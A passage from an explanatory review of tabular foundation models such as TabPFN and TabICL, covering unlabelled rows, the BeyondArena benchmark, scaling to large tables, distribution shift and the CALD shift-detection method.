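The attribution describes the network correctly, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about patients. Kobialka and colleagues calculated exact SHAP values for a similar prior with three features, none of which affected the label within any process. The two features that helped identify the process received average attributions of about 0.13 and 0.08, for predictions between 0 and 1. The third feature, pure noise, received zero. The effect should be largest for small tables, because a larger context usually identifies the process by itself.

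A similar problem arises when people choose the feature values. An engineer might use a network to decide which oven temperature to test next. The network treats each temperature as if the process had produced it, and so as evidence about how temperature affects the product, although it reflects only the engineer's choice.

Non-separability also undermines the martingale check, a popular test of whether a network behaves as a Bayesian. The check draws a label for a new row from the network's own prediction, adds the labeled row to the context, and predicts the original query row again. Averaged over the possible labels, the prediction shouldn't change, because data simulated from a Bayesian's current beliefs can't shift those beliefs on average.

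With A and B, an exact Bayesian fails this test. With no context, its prediction for a query row with feature 1 is 0.69. After the tester adds a row that also has feature 1, with a label drawn from that same prediction, the new prediction is 0.75 if the label is positive and 0.67 if it is negative, or 0.73 on average. The prediction rises because the Bayesian treats the added feature as further evidence for B, even though the tester chose it. The label draw also ignores the query row. Drawing the entire new row, including its features, from the exact prediction given the context and the query row would remove the drift.

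Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift of this kind in exact calculations with the cluster prior, which involved no network. A failed martingale check is therefore weak evidence against a network with a non-separable prior, because the network could still be approximating the Bayesian answer almost perfectly.

### Using rows without labels

If one unlabelled row carries information about the process, many such rows should carry more. This could help when labels are expensive, for instance if the clinic had 50 diagnosed patients and another 500 with measurements only. Under the cluster prior with two labelled rows, adding eight unlabelled rows lowers the best achievable loss by 34%, but under a separable prior it would not lower the loss at all.

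The network also has to be able to use unlabelled rows. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can learn the best classifier from labelled rows but gains nothing from unlabelled ones, so using them requires more layers.

Kobialka and colleagues therefore trained SemiTabICL, a TabICL variant with 8.5 million parameters, on the ordinary TabICLv2 prior, replacing the labels of some context rows with a learned "no label" vector. They tested it on 150 TALENT classification datasets with 16 to 96 labelled rows and 2 to 10 times as many unlabelled ones. SemiTabICL averaged 73.3% accuracy, against 72.6% for a comparable network that did not use the unlabelled rows, and was better on 81% of the datasets. The comparable network reached 77.9% when it received the extra rows with their true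 labels, so adding the rows without labels gave about an eighth of the improvement from adding them with labels.

Shuffling each column of the unlabelled rows separately removed the gain. This preserves each column's distribution but destroys the relationships between columns, so the network must have been using those relationships. The gain should also be larger when the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. On a second collection of datasets, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points where the label caused the features or shared a hidden cause with them, and by 0.3 points where the features caused the label. With only three datasets in the latter group, the difference was far from significant.

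Self-training is an older way to use unlabelled rows. The network predicts their labels, and its most confident predictions are then used as if they were true labels. In the same test, this lowered TabICL's accuracy by 0.3 points and greatly increased its log loss, probably because the network became overconfident. Predicted labels can still be useful for estimating quantities such as regression coefficients. Zhang and colleagues used TabPFN to fill in missing labels before making such estimates, and in most settings their results were more accurate than those of a specialised statistical method.

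Unlabelled rows also complicate benchmarks, because a model could use the test rows as unlabelled data and gain an advantage over models that predict each row separately. Standard networks block attention between query rows, but their software sometimes lets information pass between those rows in other ways. TabPFN-2.5's usual code, for example, computes some normalisation from the context and query rows together. Kobialka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state whether models may use other test rows and, if not, check that a prediction stays the same when those rows change.

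Developers could make a prior separable by drawing two independent causal models for each table, one for the features and one for the label. This would remove the misleading attributions and the risk of fitting the features at the expense of the label, but it would also remove the benefit of unlabelled rows. Kobialka and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the strength of the connection varies from table to table.

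## Large tables and unseen groups

Nagler's analysis suggests that a fixed network gains less and less from extra rows once the context is longer than its pretraining tables. TabArena is a poor test of this because only two of its 51 datasets have more than 100,000 rows, by Cheng and colleagues' count. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces the BeyondArena benchmark to cover long tables, as well as predictions for later years and new hospitals.

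### What BeyondArena tests

The team examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142. Most of the rejected ones were duplicates, had no real application or were never meant for prediction. The smallest tables in the benchmark have about a hundred training rows, and the team cut the largest down to a million.

Each dataset is split according to how its predictions will be used. An investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions can use a random split, because the labelled and unlabelled transactions come from the same pool. A bank that wants to block fraud as it happens needs a temporal split, even for the same table, with all test rows later than the training rows. A grouped split keeps all rows from one patient, hospital or customer together in either the training set or the test set.

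The main comparison has 11 models. The eight conventional ones are a linear model, five tree-based methods and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. For each conventional model, the team tried 25 random settings and combined the results into an ensemble. The three foundation models, TabICLv2, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, ran without fine-tuning. More tuning might have helped the conventional models, since TabArena tries about 200 settings, and fine-tuning might have helped some of the foundation models.

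A foundation model was significantly better than all conventional models on 50% of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another 20%. On the remaining 42 datasets, the foundation models were clearly worse than the best conventional model. These figures use the best of three foundation models for each dataset, and a user would not know in advance which one that is. TabICLv2 was the sole winner on 19% of the datasets and TabPFN-2.6 on 10.5%.

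The best method varied with the type of table:

| Datasets | Number | Best average rank | Pairs of methods that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 103 | TabICLv2 | 76% |
| Temporal splits | 21 | RealMLP | 44% |
| Grouped splits | 18 | RealMLP | 5% |
| 100 to 1,000 training rows | 52 | TabICLv2 | 46% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 38 | TabPFN-2.6 | 61% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 30 | RealMLP | 56% |
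| More than 100,000 | 22 | RealMLP | 56% |
| More than 100 columns | 51 | RealMLP | 59% |
| A column with more than 50 categories | 30 | CatBoost | 59% |

RealMLP also has the highest overall Elo rating, 1,283, compared with 1,224 for TabPFN-2.6 and 1,205 for TabICLv2. (An untuned XGBoost has 1,000.) But TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT did not run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so the team substituted the scores of an untuned random forest, which is rated 875. This lowers TabPFN-2.6's rating by an unknown amount.

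Several of the authors work at Prior Labs, and two of them helped build TabPFN-2.6, so they had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. However, David Holzmüller helped develop both RealMLP and TabICLv2.

### Two properties that predict a poor rank

In the table, foundation models seem to have trouble with at least five kinds of data, but the categories overlap. Companies that log events over time often have tables with millions of rows and hundreds of columns, so a model that does badly on long tables will also look bad on temporal and wide ones.

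To separate these effects, Purucker and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted the best foundation model's rank on each dataset from eight yes-or-no properties of the dataset. They ranked 28 entries, this time including TabPFN-3 and leaving out the filled-in scores. Only two properties were significant. Having more than 100,000 training rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places (95% interval 4.7 to 11.3), and a grouped split worsened it by 5.9 (3.2 to 8.7).

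The other apparent weaknesses mostly disappeared. The fourth column below gives the gap one would expect if only size mattered. It is a rough calculation from the published figures, which multiplies the difference between the second and third columns by 8.0 places.

| Property | Large tables among datasets with it | Large tables among the rest | Gap expected from size alone | Gap observed | Gap after controlling for the other properties |
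|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal split | 57% | 8% | 3.9 places | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| More than 100 columns | 35% | 4% | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Many categories | 43% | 8% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Table size accounts for nearly all of the gap on temporal and wide tables, and for about two thirds of it on tables with many categories. These estimates are uncertain. Only nine of the temporal datasets are not large, and the interval for the temporal effect runs from −2.8 to 3.1 places. The interval for the effect of many categories reaches 4.7 places, so a real weakness on those tables is still quite possible.

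Dataset size can't explain the effect of grouping, because grouped datasets are hardly more likely to be large than others. Among the 120 datasets with at most 100,000 training rows, the best foundation model still ranked 5.6 places lower with a grouped split. But with only 18 grouped datasets, there is little evidence about which conventional model is best for them.

A separate test compared the foundation models' error across the four size bands, on a scale where the best method on a dataset scores 0 and the worst scores 1. From the smallest band to the largest, the averages were 0.18, 0.14, 0.21 and 0.53. The first three don't differ significantly, but the last is clearly higher than all of them. The paper concludes that performance drops at around 100,000 rows, but the bands are too coarse to locate the drop that precisely, since the top one extends to a million rows.

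Results also vary a lot between individual tables. *FTFM* (2026), a report on another foundation model, includes BeyondArena's results for each dataset. One dataset is an American Express table with about a million training rows, where the task is to predict default by customers who are not in the context. TabPFN-3's error on it was 0.062, compared with 0.055 for RealMLP and 0.056 for CatBoost. But on a temporal table about shoppers, also in the large band, TabPFN-3 had a slightly lower error than both (0.347, against 0.352 and 0.356).

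Size may not fully explain the foundation models' weaker results on tables with random splits either. Purucker and colleagues compared models on 20 new datasets that would have qualified for TabArena. The foundation models lead on TabArena's own datasets, but on these 20 they did much worse and fell behind RealMLP, while the conventional models' ratings hardly changed. They attribute this to the new tables being longer, wider and richer in categories. But developers had been checking their models against TabArena's datasets for a year, which could also explain the drop, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

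### Predicting for a hospital outside the context

Suppose the 300 heart patients come from five hospitals, with 60 patients each, and the rates of heart disease at the five hospitals are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The table has no hospital column, but each hospital measures and records data slightly differently. One rounds blood pressure to the nearest ten, and another's laboratory reads cholesterol slightly high. A flexible model can learn to recognise the hospital from these differences.

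With a random split, recognising the hospital helps. If the measurements are otherwise unrelated to the disease, it lowers the average loss to 0.56, from 0.61 when predicting 30% for everyone. But suppose the query rows come from a sixth hospital, which happens to round blood pressure just like the hospital with the 10% rate. The rounding is no guide to how many of its patients are ill. If the new hospital's habits match those of one of the old five at random and its expected rate is 30%, a model that relies on them has an average loss of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.61 it would get by ignoring them and predicting 30% for everyone.

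A network pretrained on randomly split tables has only been trained to predict rows from groups that also appear in the labelled rows. The TabPFN v2 generator does produce some tables with clusters of similar rows, but a random split puts rows from every large cluster on both sides. Recognising clusters therefore lowers the training loss, and training never penalises the network for relying on them. This plausibly explains the poor results on grouped data, but it is still conjecture. A direct test would train two otherwise identical networks, one with grouped tasks and one without.

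A related explanation has better evidence. An analyst who tunes a conventional model can hold out whole hospitals when comparing settings, and reject settings that score badly because they rely on the rounding of blood pressure. A foundation model with fixed weights has no such step. Purucker and colleagues compared random validation splits with grouped or temporal ones for three conventional models. The grouped or temporal splits gave better results in nearly all cases, with large gains for LightGBM and the linear model and almost none for extra trees. The test used only one train-test split per dataset and doesn't show how much of the foundation models' deficit this advantage explains.

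Splitting rows at random for the final test can hide how hard it is to predict for unseen groups. In the *musk* dataset, each row describes one shape of a molecule, and most molecules appear in several rows. With a random split, almost every model had an error of zero because the training rows included other shapes of the same molecules. Holding out whole molecules made the task hard again and changed the models' ranking.

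The results also depend on how the benchmark prepares the table. If each row has its own label, as with patients grouped by hospital, BeyondArena deletes the column that identifies the group so that models can't overfit to it. If all rows in a group share one label, as with a credit-card customer's monthly statements, BeyondArena replaces the identifier with 50 columns that summarise the group. In tests with default settings, leaving out these steps made most models worse on average but improved TabPFN-2.6 substantially. Purucker and colleagues therefore think the benchmark understates how well TabPFN-2.6 performs on grouped data.

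A hospital identifier could help the network make predictions for patients from a different hospital, possibly because it shows which context rows belong together. The network could then attribute a high rate to the hospital rather than to the way its staff round blood pressure.

### Why a million rows are hard to use

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) tests the effect of table length by varying the number of rows within each dataset. Comparing different datasets can't prove that length itself is the problem, because long tables also differ from short ones in industry and prediction task. The study uses eight tables on subjects such as weather, flight delays and bank fraud, with training sets from 10,000 to about ten million rows, and keeps the test rows fixed.

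Tuned trees and neural networks kept improving with more rows on most of the tables, often up to the largest size. Their errors followed a power law, error = a × (N / 10,000)^(−b) + c, where N is the number of rows and c is the part of the error that more data can't remove. For three of the datasets, b was between 0.16 and 0.18, so ten times as many rows remove about a third of the reducible error. A foundation model that improves more slowly can fall behind on tables with many rows, even if its own accuracy never drops.

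The foundation models differed much more from one another. TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular gained from longer contexts more consistently than TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 did, in some cases up to a million rows. So in-context learning itself doesn't seem to stop working at 100,000 rows. Rubachev and colleagues could not say what the newer models do differently. Network size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the larger versions of Kumo Tabular did not consistently gain more than the smaller ones. The study doesn't directly compare foundation models with tuned ones.

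One possible explanation is that the pretraining tables were too short. TabICLv2 was trained on tables of at most 60,000 rows, so a million-row context is about 17 times longer than any it was trained on. Its developers found that lengthening the pretraining tables greatly improved its rank on long datasets, which supports this explanation. Their experiment stopped at 60,000 rows, though, so it is only a guess that longer pretraining tables would keep helping up to a million.

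Another possible cause is attention fading, Qu and colleagues' term for attention spreading over too many rows. They cite a theoretical result that the logarithmic scaling used in TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 is necessary to prevent it. Yet both models were far behind on BeyondArena's large tables. Either the scaling doesn't fully prevent fading or fading isn't the main cause, and no experiment on real tables has shown which.

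Large tables are also difficult because the compute needed for attention grows quadratically with the size of the context. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) discusses networks that would avoid this by compressing the context into a fixed-size state, but calls it unclear whether a state that generalises exists. BeyondArena had to raise the time limit for TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.6 from about five hours to twelve. On the five largest datasets, TabICLv2 made a single pass instead of averaging several, which probably lowered its accuracy, though the BeyondArena paper doesn't measure by how much.

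More rows can even make predictions worse if they come from the wrong period. In one of Rubachev and colleagues' experiments, the training rows were flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and the test rows were flights from 2024. The researchers also had up to 40,000 labelled flights from 2023, which were much closer to the test conditions. Adding these to TabPFN-3.5's context helped a lot when there were few pandemic flights, but predictions for 2024 got worse again as the number of pandemic flights grew. A neural network was generally more stable, and sometimes kept improving, when the 2023 flights were used only to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. The same pattern appeared in experiments on weather and cooking times. This supports the idea that tuned models benefit from a validation step that in-context learning lacks.

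### Prior Labs' tests and changes

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 a month before BeyondArena appeared and had already tested it on long tables. *TabPFN-3* reports results on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows: nine for classification and four for regression, the latter with temporal splits. In a single forward pass, TabPFN-3 outperformed TabICLv2 and versions of XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM that had been tuned for eight hours. On the four datasets with at least a million rows, the team also cut the training set to 100,000, 250,000 and 500,000 rows. TabPFN-3 had the best average score at every size.

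Several differences between the two tests could explain why TabPFN-3 does well in this one but is far behind on BeyondArena's large tables. Prior Labs compared TabPFN-3 with tuned trees but not with tuned neural networks, and RealMLP is the strongest model on BeyondArena's large tables. Prior Labs also limited its test to tables with at most 200 features. At least seven of BeyondArena's 22 large tables have more, and TabPFN-3's early compression of rows is a known risk for tables that are both long and wide. The company also chose the 13 datasets itself. Its result is good evidence that TabPFN-3 can beat tuned trees on some long, fairly narrow tables, but it doesn't establish a general lead at that size.

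TabPFN-3.5 followed in September. Its prior includes grouped tasks, in which the query rows come from a different group than the context rows. *TabPFN-3.5* reports first place on BeyondArena overall and better results than TabPFN-3 on every type of data. It also states that tuned and ensembled neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large data. On grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of the other models, although the confidence intervals are wide.

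For grouped datasets in which each row has its own label, Prior Labs did not follow the official procedure. It gave the TabPFN models the group identifier that BeyondArena normally deletes, and did the same for TabFM when comparing it on smaller tables. The change had a considerable effect on the Elo ratings:

| Model | Grouped, up to 100,000 rows: without identifier | With identifier | All grouped: without identifier | With identifier |
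|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,240 (6th) | 1,288 (1st) | 1,187 (9th) | 1,267 (4th) |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,139 | 1,176 | 1,078 | 1,108 |
| TabFM | 1,167 | 1,187 | not reported | not reported |

TabPFN-3.5's first place on the smaller grouped tables therefore depends on the identifier. There is a reasonable case for including it, since anyone who combines data from several hospitals knows where each record came from. Prior Labs also gave the identifier to the other models, and none improved. But the company tested only their default settings, and acknowledges that the tuned versions might have benefited too.

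The effect of the grouped tasks in the prior is harder to judge because Prior Labs has published no version trained without them. On the smaller grouped tables, TabPFN-3.5 leads TabPFN-3 by 112 points with the identifier and by 101 without it, so most of the improvement does not come from the identifier. It could come from the grouped tasks, but TabPFN-3.5 also has a wider network and better encodings, and it gained more than 200 points on TabArena, which has no grouped tasks.

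Other recent models have similar difficulties. The smaller version of *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026), released in October, is competitive with several established foundation models on TabArena. On BeyondArena, however, it is rated 979 on grouped splits and 1,009 on temporal ones, about the same as untuned XGBoost. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which describes a family of models from November, concentrates on the 103 datasets with random splits because the models "do not model temporal or grouped structure". It reports second place on those datasets, 58 points behind Kumo Tabular, and fourth place on all 142.

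## When the rows to be predicted differ from the labelled rows

BeyondArena's grouped and temporal splits show that predicting for a new hospital or a later year can be difficult, but they do not identify what changed between the labelled rows and the rows to be predicted. Some changes do little harm to a good model, but others are impossible to correct, or even detect, without new labels.

### Three kinds of shift

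Suppose the clinic has its 300 diagnosed patients and then starts to see different ones.

- Covariate shift: the features change in frequency, but their relation to the label stays the same. The 300 patients were mostly in their fifties and the new ones are mostly in their seventies. A 75-year-old with given measurements has the same risk as before.
- Label shift: the labels change in frequency, but each class looks the same as before. The clinic begins to screen the general public, and the share of patients with heart disease falls from 30% to 10%. Those who have it resemble the earlier patients who had it.
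- Concept shift: the relation between features and label changes. A new drug halves the risk for people with high cholesterol, so the same measurements now mean a lower risk.

Covariate shift makes prediction harder because the context contains few patients of the kind to be predicted, such as 75-year-olds, for the network to learn from. If the network does predict the right risk for 75-year-olds, that prediction stays correct however many of them appear in the rows to be predicted.

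Label shift makes the probabilities wrong, but anyone who knows the new rate can correct them. Suppose the network correctly gave a patient a 70% probability of illness when 30% of patients were ill, and the rate has since fallen to 10%. The overall odds of illness have fallen from 3:7 to 1:9, a factor of 3.86. Dividing this patient's odds of 7:3, or 2.33, by the same factor gives 0.60, which is a probability of 38%. The correction divides every patient's odds by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change.

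Most real shifts are mixtures. A hospital in another country may have older patients, less heart disease and different rules for diagnosing it.

### Why the usual prior leaves shift out

Ordinary pretraining splits each table's rows at random into context and query rows, so in every table the two sets have the same relation between features and label and the same underlying frequencies. A network lowers its loss by relying on this match. Longer pretraining on the same prior would only strengthen that reliance, because the two sets always match under that prior.

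With label shift, a statistician could estimate the new rate of illness from the new patients' measurements as a group. If only 10% of a thousand new patients are ill, for example, fewer of them will have high cholesterol. The standard network can't make this estimate because it predicts each query row separately. With concept shift, the data may contain no sign of the change. Neither the old records nor the new measurements show what the drug does.

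### How much accuracy the models lose

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured TabPFN's accuracy on rows like those in the context and on rows from a different population. Seven of their 14 datasets are ordinary tables:

| Dataset | Context rows | New rows | Accuracy on similar rows | Accuracy on new rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 2,000–2,500 m elevation | Above 3,000 m | 90.4% | 6.9% |
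| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% |
| Bank marketing | May–August 2008 | October–November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| Income (Folktables) | One US state | Another state | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Credit default | University education | Graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency admissions | Elective admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Income (Adult) | Men | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% |

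The heart disease example resembles the clinic's situation. Predictions based on labelled Cleveland patients were wrong for about a third of Hungarian patients, compared with 18% of other Cleveland patients.

Accuracy rose in the last two rows, so the size of a drop doesn't measure robustness by itself. In the Adult data, from the 1994 US census, fewer women than men had high incomes, which makes "low income" a safer guess for women. Another population can be harder to predict, even for a model with plenty of labelled rows from it. To separate a population's difficulty from the effect of the change in population, one would also have to test a model whose context comes from the new population.

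Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested more models on fewer datasets. They ran four TabPFN versions (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), both TabICL versions, Mitra, LimiX and TabFM with default settings on three datasets from TableShift, a public benchmark for shifted tables:

- HELOC: will a consumer repay a home equity credit line? The share of each label differs between the two test sets.
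- Childhood Lead: does a child have a high level of lead in the blood? The split is by household poverty.
- Voting: did a person vote? The new rows come from the southern United States and the context rows from the other regions.

The reported drops in ROC-AUC (the area under the ROC curve) ranged from 0.003 on Voting to 0.060 on Childhood Lead. TabFM and LimiX needed too much computation to run on Voting. Models that did better on familiar rows usually did better on shifted rows too. TabPFN-3 also lost accuracy, although its training included shifted tasks.

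Loza and colleagues write that every model did worse on shifted rows than on familiar ones, but their plot of the gaps includes a few slightly negative values. The HELOC result is odd if the shift is mainly in the labels, because ROC-AUC compares random positive rows with random negative ones and so stays the same if only their proportions change. A drop means that the rows within each class differed too, or that chance played a part. The familiar test set for HELOC had only 278 rows, so a ROC-AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03 even with balanced classes.

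The study's comparison of real with synthetic pretraining is unreliable because it groups the TabPFN models and TabFM with models pretrained on real data, although their developers pretrained them on synthetic tables. The paper itself describes TabFM's synthetic training in another section. The study also includes no boosted trees or other conventional models, so it can't show whether foundation models are more sensitive to shift than conventional ones.

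### A shift that TabPFN handled well

In their introduction to TabPFN for statisticians, Zhang and colleagues got a much more favourable result under simulated covariate shift. Their tables had one feature between 0 and 1. Five sixths of the context rows fell in the lower half and five sixths of the test rows in the upper half. The label was a fixed function of the feature, such as cos(2πx) − 1, plus noise.

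A recent statistical method designed for covariate shift fits one model to half of the labelled rows, uses that model to guess labels for extra rows from the new distribution, and then chooses among further models by how well they match those guesses. In a comparison on five functions, TabPFN was more accurate than this method for four of them, even though it received no information about the new distribution. With about 800 or more context rows, TabPFN was at least as accurate as a version of the method that received the true average labels instead of guesses.

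The shift was mild in two respects. About 100 of the 600 context rows still fell in the upper half, so the network had few examples from that range rather than none. The relation between feature and label was also the same in both sets by construction, which may not hold for Cleveland and Hungary.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN with other methods on the same shifted rows, whereas Loza and colleagues compared each model's results on shifted rows with its own results on familiar ones. A model can lose accuracy under shift and still outperform the other methods.

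### Beyond the range of the context

Covariate shift is much harder to handle when new values lie outside the range of the labelled ones. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fitted TabPFN to 31 points from simple functions, including a straight line, and tested its predictions beyond the range of those points. The predictions stayed close to the last observed label. If the data follow y = 2x up to x = 1, for example, the prediction at x = 3 would be about 2, while the true value is 6. TabPFN's predicted range of likely values did widen outside the data, which gives the user some warning. Tree models usually predict a constant there too, because they have no split thresholds beyond the last training value.

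A flat continuation is defensible, since 31 points aren't enough to establish that a linear trend continues beyond them. But it is a poor choice for, say, an engineer who has tested a material up to 200 degrees and needs an estimate for 250.

The forest data are an extreme case. Above 3,000 metres, TabPFN was right half as often as random guessing would be, which with seven forest types is about 14% of the time. The forest there consists of subalpine conifers, while the labelled rows came from a mixed forest lower down. TabPFN predicts from labelled examples, so it can hardly identify a type that is rare or missing among them.

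Nguyen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for very distant rows. If a query row is so unlike the context that its attention scores are nearly the same for every context row, a network with a single attention layer would average over the whole context and give every such row the same prediction. Its accuracy would then depend on how often that prediction was correct, which would be seldom for the forests and often for women's incomes in 1994. They present this as an idealised limit, and real networks have many layers.

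TabPFN-3's prior adds prediction tasks with shifted query rows, partly to teach the network to extrapolate. *TabPFN-3* gives one example where the model continues a pattern beyond the data and CatBoost does not. CatBoost is a weak baseline for extrapolation because it is a tree model. The example also uses special preprocessing. The usual preprocessing includes soft clipping, which compresses extreme values, and quantile transformations, which typically give the same number to every value above the largest one in the context. A network given only these transformed values couldn't distinguish 250 degrees from 2,500. The example shows that extrapolation is possible, but not how often it works on real tables or with default settings.

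### Putting drift into the prior

The most direct remedy is to train on tables in which the process that generates the rows changes. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) cites the Wild-Time benchmark, in which none of 13 earlier methods for making models robust consistently outperformed ordinary training on data that change over time.

Their own method modifies the original TabPFN prior:

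1. The program draws a structural causal model, in which each connection between variables has a numerical weight.
2. It draws several time periods and a number of rows for each.
3. A second causal model takes the period as its input and outputs changes to a few of the weights in the first.
4. The program generates each period's rows with that period's weights and attaches the period to every row.
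5. The network receives labelled rows from earlier periods and predicts labels in later ones.

Suppose cholesterol's weight in the risk of heart disease is 1.0 in 2021, 0.8 in 2022 and 0.6 in 2023. A network that treats all rows alike would use roughly the average, 0.8. A network trained on drifting tables can learn to continue the trend and use 0.4 for 2024. The same construction produces all three kinds of shift, depending on which connection in the graph changes.

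Helli and colleagues tested the network on eight synthetic and ten real datasets. On later periods, it reached an accuracy of 0.744, against 0.688 for the strongest alternative, and a ROC-AUC of 0.832 against 0.786. The alternatives included boosted trees, the original TabPFN and the methods from Wild-Time. This is a large gain, but the tables were fairly small and had a time index, and the synthetic ones were toy problems built to show drift.

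In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested the drift-trained network on their 14 datasets and reported that it did not close the gap between familiar and shifted rows. On shifted rows, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard TabPFN. This is their headline figure, and it does not measure the change in the gap. The average covers 15 results because one dataset appears in two versions.

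Averaged across the published accuracies, the drift-trained network was 1.6 points less accurate on familiar rows and 1.4 points less accurate on shifted rows, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 12.0 to 11.7 points. More than half of the loss on familiar rows came from the forest data, where accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.7%. The loss on shifted rows came from image and text data that other networks had converted into tables with 512 to 1,024 columns, where accuracy fell by 2.8 points on average. On the seven ordinary tables, average accuracy on shifted rows rose by 0.3 points, entirely because it rose from 6.9% to 10.6% on the forest data.

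The test was also hard for this method. Of the seven ordinary tables, only the bank data are split by time, and the two networks were equally accurate on the later rows. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the drift prior assumes gradual change, and the change from one hospital to another isn't gradual. The standard model was probably TabPFN-2.5, which is three years newer than the original TabPFN behind the drift-trained model, so part of the difference may be unrelated to drift. Still, the results show that training on one kind of shift doesn't protect against shift in general.

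TabPFN-3's temporal tasks follow a similar idea. They are generated by a dynamic structural causal model, in which a variable can depend on values from earlier time steps, as this month's blood pressure depends on last month's. These tasks may have helped TabPFN-3 get the good results that Prior Labs reports on four regression datasets with temporal splits. The results don't establish this, because TabPFN-3 also differs from its predecessors in its architecture and most other parts of its prior. Training the same network with and without the temporal tasks would test whether they help.

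### A warning method

Training may not cover every shift, so users may want to know when one has occurred. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method for detecting shifts, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which needs no labels for the new rows.

The user sets aside some labelled rows that are not in the context, called the anchor. In the experiments the context had 1,024 rows, and the anchor and each batch of new rows had 128. The procedure for a batch is:

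1. Run the network on the batch and save its predicted classes.
2. Fine-tune only the decoder, the last part of the network, for 50 steps. The training has two goals: correct predictions for the anchor, and predictions for the batch that contradict the saved ones.
3. Record the loss on the anchor and restore the original decoder.

The user first computes the anchor loss for each of 50 batches known to come from the same source as the context. A new batch triggers an alarm if its anchor loss is lower than about 95% of these reference losses.

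A low anchor loss is a warning sign that the batch differs from the anchor. If the batch resembles the anchor, the two goals conflict, because the same decoder must classify similar patients correctly in the anchor and incorrectly in the batch. The anchor loss then stays high. If the batch differs, the decoder can change its answers there with little effect on the anchor, and the anchor loss falls.

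The same argument in symbols is that one small training step changes the anchor loss by about

−η‖gₐ‖² − η⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩

where η is the step size, gₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ is the gradient of the disagreement loss. Suppose η is 0.01 and ‖gₐ‖² is 4. If the gradients conflict, with an inner product of −3, the anchor loss falls by only 0.01. If they are unrelated, with an inner product of 0, it falls by 0.04.

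Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than 4.8 points, the most they would expect from chance. Seven of their datasets meet this definition and seven do not. The table averages their published rates for CALD and three of the 15 simpler methods they tested:

| Method | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
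| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (direction of the internal vectors) | 76% | 64% |
| MMD (distance between feature distributions) | 94% | 17% |

With TabICLv2, CALD has the best balance. With TabPFN-2.5, it is no better than GradOrth and missed 81% of the shifted batches in a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. Checking whether the network has become less confident detects as many harmful shifts as the better version of CALD. This check raises somewhat more false alarms but needs far less computation. CALD took 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN-2.5 and 2.8 seconds with TabICLv2.

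Some of the "false" alarms might be useful in practice. Both versions of CALD raised an alarm for nearly every batch of the bank marketing data, which count as harmless despite a drop of 4.4 points. But they did the same for hospital readmissions, where accuracy had improved. CALD responds to changes in the features, but without labels it can't directly observe whether the network predicts the new rows correctly.

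If a new batch comes from the same source and the settings were fixed in advance, the probability of a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. For these results, however, Nguyen and colleagues chose each learning rate using batches they knew to be shifted, which a user wouldn't have. In the four best results on harmless shifts, this procedure fell back to the smallest learning rate. They report that a fixed learning rate detects shift about as well on average.

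There is also a theorem that the anchor loss will be lower under shift, but it applies only if the new rows differ enough from the anchor inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that this condition failed on all ten benchmarks they tested, so the proof doesn't explain why CALD works on these data. The mechanism behind it has better support, since the two gradients conflicted less under shift on nine of the ten benchmarks. When the team removed the disagreement goal, detection fell to chance.

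CALD isn't designed for pure label shift or concept shift. If a new drug changes the risk of heart disease while the patients' measurements stay the same, no method can detect the change until new diagnoses arrive.

### People who respond to the model

The shifts described so far would have happened without the model, but sometimes the model causes a shift. Helli and colleagues mention fraud detection, where fraudsters adapt to the system meant to catch them.

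Suppose a bank has records on 200 borrowers. Of the 100 with at most two credit cards, 5 defaulted, and of the 100 with more cards, 20 did. The network gives new applicants a 5% or 20% risk depending on how many cards they have. The next 200 applicants start out split the same way, but they find this out, and half of those with more than two cards close enough to get down to two before applying. If these 50 people are typical of their original group, 10 of them will default. The group with at most two cards now has 150 people and 15 defaults, a rate of 10%, but the network still predicts 5%.

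Nobody's risk of default has changed in this example. The bank sees a covariate shift, because more applicants have few cards, and also a concept shift, because having few cards is now a weaker predictor of default. More records from before the change would only increase the network's confidence in the outdated 5%.

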